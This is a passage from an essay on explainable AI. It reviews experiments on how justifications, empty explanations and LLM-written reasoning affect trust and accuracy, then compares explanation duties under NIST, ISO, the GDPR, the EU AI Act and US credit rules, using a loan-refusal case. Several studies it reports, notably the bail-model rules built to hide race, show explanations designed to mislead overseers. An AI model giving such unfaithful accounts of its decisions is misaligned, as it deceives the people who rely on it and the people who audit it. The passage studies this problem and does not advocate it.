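Some early evidence in favour of justification came from expert systems. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested 20 practising auditors, all of whom had worked for more than six years, on a simulated system that assessed an imaginary medical products company. The auditors rated how far they believed each of the system's six conclusions, could open one of three kinds of explanation, and then rated their belief again. The three kinds were a trace like MYCIN's, a causal justification like XPLAIN's and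 a description of the system's overall strategy. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes the most. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* adds that the auditors spent more time on traces and justifications than on strategy descriptions.

Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions rest on judgement and are hard to check. But in those fields it is also hardest to tell whether stronger belief is an improvement, because that depends on whether the conclusion is right. Justifications may also improve users' overall opinion of a system. In *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, they affected most of the ratings users gave a system, even those for ease of use.

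Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, did check people's decisions against the truth. Their classifier used 23 measures of a stock to predict whether its price would rise or fall over ten business days, and was right 58.5% of the time. A program then wrote a few sentences about each prediction by comparing two quantities for every input:

effect = weight × this stock's value

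importance = weight × average value for the predicted class

An input with high importance but little effect counts as "missing evidence". For instance, late payments usually contribute a lot to a refusal under the lender's formula. If an applicant who had never paid late was refused, this method's output would include the absence of late payments, and a loan officer might look at her case again.

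Biran and McKeown asked 33 crowd workers with no special investing experience 1,948 questions about whether to buy or avoid a stock. The workers saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with a chart of the main effects, the written justification, or both.

| | Prediction only | Chart | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 23.9% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 85.2% | 81.9% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
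| Average return | 1.71% | 2.10% | 2.79% | 2.42% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

Accuracy rose while agreement with the classifier fell slightly, so the justifications did more than persuade people to follow it. The absolute numbers are strange, though, because someone who tossed a coin would be right about half the time. The figures for people who saw only the prediction are also inconsistent. They bought 15.5% of the stocks that later rose, and 56.6% of their purchases rose, so they bought at most 0.155 / 0.566, or 27%, of all the stocks. The classifier predicted a rise for about half, so they must have disagreed with it at least 23% of the time, but the table gives 15%. Until someone explains this, the study is weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

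The sentences came from the classifier's weights, so they were faithful as well as persuasive, and the study also doesn't show that people benefit from a justification unrelated to the model. The chart showed the same kind of information without the prose, and Biran and McKeown found no significant difference in accuracy between the two.

### Explanations with no content

People sometimes respond to the form of a reason more than to its content. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new.

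*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports those figures and tests the same idea on a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw sentences such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

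| Participants out of 10 who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups are tiny, and the empty explanations still had some content. In one, users read that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. This is a poor reason, but it also promises a good outcome, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The second row is more worrying, since people felt they understood the algorithm after learning nothing about it. Eiband and colleagues sensibly suggest that later experiments should compare real explanations with empty ones, and not only with no explanation.

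The effect doesn't always appear. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess, with advice from an AI, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants also got plausible explanations that had little connection to the model, and they were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation. Participants mostly went with their own intuition, and perhaps the advice was easier to dismiss when they disagreed with the reason given for it.

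*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

### A misleading account of a bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to deceive people with an explanation that would pass an ordinary fidelity test. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to decide whether a defendant was too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a set of rules that did the opposite, and three simpler sets of rules that copied its decisions.

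Forty-one of the students each saw one of the four sets and had to say whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity to the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| A copy with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| A copy with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
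| A copy with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The copies could leave out race because other facts in the data correlated with it, as savings did with late payments in the lender's case. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning evidently didn't help much.

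Being able to ask questions may have helped more. Six other students could explore different explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

By 2020, many experiments had found that people made better decisions when a model explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in all of these experiments the model was more accurate than the people, and would have done better alone than with their help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the classifier 87%, and people assisted by the classifier 75%. Anything that made people follow the classifier more often would therefore have looked like an improvement.

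For example, suppose a loan officer has to accept or reject a model's advice on 100 applications, and rejecting wrong advice always gives the right decision.

| Kind of account | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right decisions if the model is right 95 times | Right decisions if it is right 80 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 95% | 90% | 91 | 78 |
| Cautious | 85% | 30% | 84 | 82 |

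The persuasive account hardly helps the officer to tell good advice from bad, yet it wins easily when the model is nearly always right.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model and people were about equally accurate. Across the project, 1,626 people worked on beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), with around 100 in each group of the final study. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that had influenced the answer reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence on any of the three tasks.

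The overall figures combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and may have learned to be sceptical.

### Explanations written by language models

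These experiments mostly used highlighted words or sentences that people had written. Language models now write fluent arguments for their answers, and recent results are mixed.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them correct, and judged whether each answer was correct. There were five groups of 25 people.

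Half the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong answers that they rejected. The third column below follows from this. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% | 47% |
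| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% | 42% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% | 44% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their data only partly support this. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about two, and false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Arguments on both sides look the most promising, because they were the only addition that clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

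A different model wrote the one-sided argument after the original model had answered, so the argument was purely a justification. People responded to it almost as they did to the full reasoning. They rated the reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the original model had reached its answer, although these were the only accounts that might have come from that process.

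How people respond to explanations seems to depend a great deal on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to find a missing pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw a model's answer, then saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. In a second study with 100 people, none of the additions to the model's answer significantly improved accuracy.

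In a third study, 80 people answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the model's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

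This is the best result for explanations in any of these experiments, because people who saw the model's explanations did better than the model itself. A likely reason is that a verbal argument, which readers can check against the question, is easier to verify than a description of a visual pattern. The comparison with the experts may be less fair than it looks. The experts' explanations came from Bansal's study, where one of the researchers had cut them to at most two sentences and deliberately written a supporting argument for every wrong option. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have given readers more to check, or been less convincing when its answers were wrong. Even so, people left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

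Sources and visible inconsistencies may help people catch errors more than explanations do. Palod and colleagues report a study by Kim and colleagues in which language models' explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

### People's explanations of themselves

A person who makes a decision, such as a loan officer refusing a loan, may not know the reason for it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

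Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation infer the cause of their choice from common ideas about why people choose things, such as the quality of the knit, rather than observing it. As part of their evidence, they noted that outsiders who had only read about an experiment often gave the same reasons as its participants. Karvonen and colleagues found something similar in language models, which predicted each other's behaviour as accurately as their own.

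In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials, and counting later suspicions raised the figure to no more than about a quarter. Many gave reasons that fitted only the photograph in their hand. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally chosen wore none.

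These people were apparently sincere, unlike an officer who invents a reason to placate a customer. Both experiments involve quick choices between similar things, so they don't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Someone who works through a loan application with a checklist probably knows much better why he refused it.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors argued in 2019 that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people is a double standard. Courts and employers accept reasons from officials without examining their brains. If those reasons may be inaccurate too, it seems unfair to reject a model because its explanation doesn't trace the model's calculations.

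This is a good argument against demanding all ten million multiplications, but a much weaker defence of false reasons. Evidence that people misreport their reasons could also make us more careful about accepting the reasons people give, and it often does. For example, an employer accused of discrimination has to do more than report what its managers sincerely believe about themselves, because its hiring record can contradict them.

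Models are also easier to test than people. Nisbett and Wilson needed dozens of shoppers to detect the effect of position, and still couldn't tell which shoppers it had influenced. A lender can run the same application a thousand times, changing one entry each time, and learn which entries affected the decision for that applicant. It seems reasonable to expect more accuracy from a model's explanation than from a person's, since the lender can achieve it with little effort. A model may also decide every application the lender receives, so an unnoticed bias affects far more people than one loan officer's would.

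A common reply to Zerilli's argument is that people can answer questions and take responsibility. Questioning people about their motives is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because Johansson's participants readily gave details about choices they never made. Questioning works better on things that others can check. If a loan officer says he refused the applicant because of her savings, his manager can ask why he lent to three other people with even less. People can also ask a model this kind of question, as the six law students did.

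People who expect to justify their decisions might also think more carefully and decide better, but the evidence is mixed. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no effect on accuracy or strategy, but cites work by de Langhe and colleagues in which people who had to justify how they judged became more accurate on a simple task.

However, responsibility is valuable even when people don't know their own reasons accurately. A loan officer who gives a reason commits himself to it, and his employer can discipline him if he ignores it next time. Nobody can discipline a model in that sense, so a person or company has to answer to the applicant for the model's decisions. That answer still has to be accurate, and the lender can hardly take responsibility for a fault that a false explanation has hidden from it.

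### How the choice of outcome decides the comparison

Researchers who report that an explanation "works" may have measured whether people were satisfied with it, trusted the model, relied on the model correctly or could predict its output. The bail study shows how much these measures can differ. The table compares the model's own rules with the misleading copy that mentioned jail terms and missed court dates.

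| Outcome | The model's own rules | The misleading copy |
|---|---|---|
| Students who would trust the model | 9% | 88% |
| Students who would reject it, as most did when they saw its real rules | 91% | 12% |
| Predicts the model's output for ordinary defendants | 100% | 98.2% |
| Predicts what happens if only the defendant's race changes | Yes | No |

The misleading copy scores nearly ten times better on trust but very badly on correct reliance. How it scores on people's ability to predict the model depends on the questions they are asked. A researcher who tested students only on ordinary defendants would see almost no difference between the two accounts, and would discover the deception only by asking about altered cases.

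Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure and probably the least informative about accuracy. Sharma and colleagues, whose work Palod and colleagues summarise, found that people who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as genuine ones. In Cohen's visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanations rated them 4.10 out of 5 for understanding, yet corrected only 16.2% of the model's mistakes. Satisfaction isn't always misleading, since the highest ratings and the highest accuracy coincided on the LSAT questions, but a researcher who had collected only ratings could not have distinguished that case from the visual puzzles.

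People can also rely on a system sensibly without understanding it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes a six-week trial by Tullio and colleagues in an office where displays outside managers' doors estimated whether they were free to talk. Even at the end, only three participants realised that a statistical model produced the estimates, and some still thought the managers controlled the displays. But the participants gave their own judgement more weight than the display, and that may have been cautious enough.

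Bansal and colleagues prefer to measure the accuracy of the final decision, and warn that asking people to guess the model's output can favour explanations that don't improve decisions. Their measure suits a doctor or loan officer who has to accept or reject advice. A justification that helps them notice bad advice can then be the better account, and whether it describes the model matters less. For a developer looking for a hidden use of race, it is more relevant to test whether people can predict the model's output on altered cases, and an unfaithful justification would probably fail that test.

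The auditors, investors, law students and exam candidates in these experiments were all judging a system's output or the system itself, whereas the refused applicant has no advice to accept or reject. An experiment for her situation would give applicants different explanations of the same refusal, then count how many found the clerk's error or succeeded when they applied again.

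## Definitions in standards and law

When the lender answers the refused applicant, it cannot choose freely among researchers' definitions, because some official texts bind it and others influence what its suppliers and auditors expect. These texts use different terms, including "explainability", "meaningful information" and "reasons", and only some of the texts require the answer to describe the model accurately. Graziani and colleagues found that none of the technical taxonomies they reviewed took account of policymakers' vocabulary.

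### Technical standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output given the system's intended purpose. NIST adds that transparency can show what happened, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

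For the refused applicant, "what happened" is that she scored 8 when the limit was 3. The "how" is the formula. The "why" might be that the lender expects people with records like hers to miss repayments. "Your late payments tipped it" is harder to classify, because it describes part of the mechanism but answers a "why" question.

These definitions also conflict with the way many specialists use the terms. The people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed mostly tied explainability to a model's outputs and interpretability to its internals, roughly the reverse of NIST's usage. A supplier who promises a bank an "interpretable" model may mean a short formula, which would be "explainable" in NIST's terms.

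NIST's 2023 definitions do not expressly require an explanation to be correct. An earlier publication from the same agency had made correctness a separate requirement. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed these principles for systems that have to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
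- **Meaningful:** the intended audience understands them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only in conditions that suit its design, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The principle called "explanation" requires reasons, but they need not be correct or even intelligible. "Too little in savings" counts as an explanation of the refusal, and the applicant would probably find it meaningful. Only the principle of explanation accuracy rules it out. Phillips and colleagues let the level of detail vary with the audience, much as a neuroscientist describes a finding more fully to a colleague than to an undergraduate. They do not prescribe a measure of accuracy, so a lender could satisfy a measure of sufficiency but not one of comprehensiveness.

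The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors that influenced its results in a way people can understand. According to a note to the definition, this means answering "why?" without arguing that the system's action was the best one. The definition therefore excludes justification. It also excludes the savings remark, because savings did not influence the formula's result. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, covers ways to achieve explainability and interpretability.

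American terminology is changing again. In December 2026, NIST (2026) asked for comments on the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, a draft successor to its existing framework. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". OCC (2026), the regulator of US national banks, says in a framework for its examiners that the term covers the technologies officials previously called artificial intelligence, as well as their promise and potential. A simple credit-scoring model could therefore count as super intelligence in an official document. The examiners' framework covers credit decisions, and one of its sixteen components is called "Reporting & Transparency", but none has explainability or interpretability in its name.

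### "Meaningful information" in European law

The articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, which is part of the preamble, and lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

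The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. That company told CK it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrets entitled it to say no more. This apparently did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information CK received showed her to have very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy enough for the contract.

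The judges began by comparing translations of the regulation. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese versions have words for "useful" and the Romanian version has a word for "relevant". Where the English has "logic", the Czech text refers to a procedure and the Polish text to principles. The judges treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

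The phrase "actually applied" requires faithfulness, although the judgment does not use that word. If the result that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK differed from the one that led to the refusal, the company had to explain the difference.

The judges also required the explanation to be concise and intelligible. A company cannot comply just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, and it must still provide an explanation when its model is complex. The person has to be able to understand which of her personal data the system used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that she must also be able to understand how the system used them. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to the contrastive explanation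 that Mittelstadt and colleagues recommended.

It is less clear how someone in CK's position could check what a company tells her. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had listed what she needed, including her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the company's account against other cases.

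The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt that list. It held that Austria could not keep a general rule under which trade secrets override the right of access. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. In some cases, therefore, only an official or a judge will be able to check whether the explanation is faithful.

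The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This requirement helps a lender's staff but gives the loan applicant nothing directly. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed this and other high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

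Article 86 entitles people affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It can also apply when a loan officer makes the decision with the system's help, a case the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not cover. The article does not expressly mention accuracy, but a false account of the system's role would hardly count as an explanation of that role.

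### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. According to the CFPB's official commentary, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". The commentary thus requires faithfulness without defining explainability or interpretability.

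According to the notes to Regulation B's sample forms, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender does not satisfy the rule by ticking the closest reason on a form if that was not the factor it used. For example, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

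Shanklin and colleagues report two recent changes. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew, along with much else, its 2022 guidance that lenders owe accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. A 2026 rule then removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a practice could count as discrimination because of its results, even if the lender intended none. The rule kept the duty to send notices and the ban on deliberately treating people differently. Neither change affected the commentary on accurate reasons, so a lender that replaces its formula with a network must still give accurate reasons.

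### How a bank might choose its reasons

A lender that follows the rule on accuracy must still decide which reasons are the principal ones. The commentary gives two examples of how to do this but does not require any one method. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with the average of all applicants, or compared with the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

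Shanklin and colleagues studied a more elaborate method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo had proposed and the bank later applied to patent. It groups related inputs into factors that a lender can name in a letter, such as "credit history", and picks the profile of an approved applicant as a reference. It then switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the refused applicant's values, and repeats this for every possible order. Each factor's contribution is the average amount by which switching it worsens the score. The lender names the factors with the largest contributions in the letter.

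With the lender's formula, the order has no effect, and a contribution is a weight multiplied by a difference. The choice of reference still matters a great deal. In the table, the figures for applicants who barely passed and for the favourable profile are invented.

| Reference | Late payments | Debt | Time in the job | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (1 late payment, debts of 5 tenths, 3 years) | +3 | −1 | +4 | Time in the job |
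| Applicants who barely passed (1 late payment, debts of 4 tenths, 2 years) | +3 | 0 | +2 | Late payments |
| Favourable profile (no late payments, debts of 2 tenths, 6 years) | +6 | +2 | +10 | Time in the job |

All three rows are accurate about the formula. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice justifies a reference tied to the standard for approval, preferably one close to the cut-off. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her, and the notice should show where she fell short. One of the commentary's examples also uses applicants near the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, but the bank's researchers illustrated the method with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

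They found no such justification for how the method treats factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the predicted risk by 4 points, but only when both are present. Points are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The 4 points appear when the second of the two factors is switched, so each factor gets 4 points in half the orders and none in the other half, an average of 2.

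| Factor | Contribution under the bank's method | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter listing two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, but the applicant could lower her risk more by correcting either of the factors it leaves out. If her credit use were recorded incorrectly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

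Ranking factors by the last column would not always work either. Suppose the 4 points applied if *either* factor was present. Correcting only one would then change nothing, so both would score zero in that column, although together they lose her more points than anything else. The bank's method would still give each of them 2. It therefore produces the same letter whether an applicant needs to fix one thing or two.

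Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a replacement. They conclude that anyone using the method has to explain why dividing up joint effects should determine which reasons an applicant sees. They also leave two of the three choices in their scheme for measures to later work: how to judge each comparison and how to combine the results.

### The lender's three answers under each text

The lender could give the applicant its formula, tell her that her late payments were the deciding factor, or tell her that she has too little in savings. The table shows how each answer would probably fare if the formula alone made the decision.

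| Text | The formula | "Your late payments tipped it" | "Too little in savings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2023 framework | Explains the mechanism | Helps with the "why" | Not expressly excluded |
| Phillips and colleagues | Accurate, and meaningful if she can follow it | Acceptable | An explanation, but an inaccurate one |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Acceptable if she can follow it | Acceptable | Excluded |
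| GDPR | Doubtful by itself | Acceptable with more detail | Excluded |
| Regulation B | Not a statement of principal reasons | Acceptable, but perhaps incomplete | Excluded |

The GDPR entry for the formula is doubtful because the judges ruled out a *complex* formula, and this one has three terms. A court might accept it with a sentence of explanation, but would certainly reject the network's ten million parameters. Under the GDPR, the applicant must be able to tell which of her data the lender used, so the answer about late payments also needs to mention her debts and her time in the job.

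Under Regulation B, a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason for its decision. The applicant's short time in her job contributed substantially in every row of the table of references, so a letter that mentioned only late payments might break the rule even though what it said was true.

Article 86 of the AI Act would matter if a loan officer made the final decision. If he saw the score and really did refuse her because of her savings, her savings would be a main element of the decision, and the remark about them would belong in the explanation. It would be a faithful account of his decision, though still not of the formula.

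### Describing a decision and showing that it was lawful

An accurate description can reveal an illegal decision. If the network had counted the applicant's sex against her and this had been a principal reason, an accurate notice would have to list it. The lender would then comply with the notice rule while admitting to discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues report that Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. The requirement would not have this effect on a lender that could cite savings instead.

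The notice does not have to show that the decision was fair or wise, so the lender need not defend, for instance, counting a late payment as three points. Other rules can require the lender to defend its practice. Under the GDPR, a company may make a fully automated decision of this kind only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The company must also be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles. A justification is useful here if it concerns what the lender really does. Evidence that late payers often default would help to defend the formula, but an argument about savings would not.

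Accurate letters also do not show whether error rates differ between two groups of borrowers. Before 2026, such a difference might have supported a claim under Regulation B's effects test, but applicants would have needed other evidence to discover it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the main purpose of explaining a single decision is to let people express their view and contest the result. The judges suggested describing which changes would have altered the outcome. This is awkward given that purpose, because Huang and Grote argue that such statements are an inefficient way to find errors in data. Suppose a clerk has wrongly entered two late payments in a loan applicant's record. "With four years in your job, you would have got the loan" is true, but it gives the applicant no reason to suspect the error.

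She could use her separate right under the GDPR to see the data the lender holds about her. Huang and Grote propose another remedy, letting people try a limited number of changes on the model themselves. The applicant could enter her record as she remembers it, with no late payments. If the result changed to an approval, she would know which entry to dispute.
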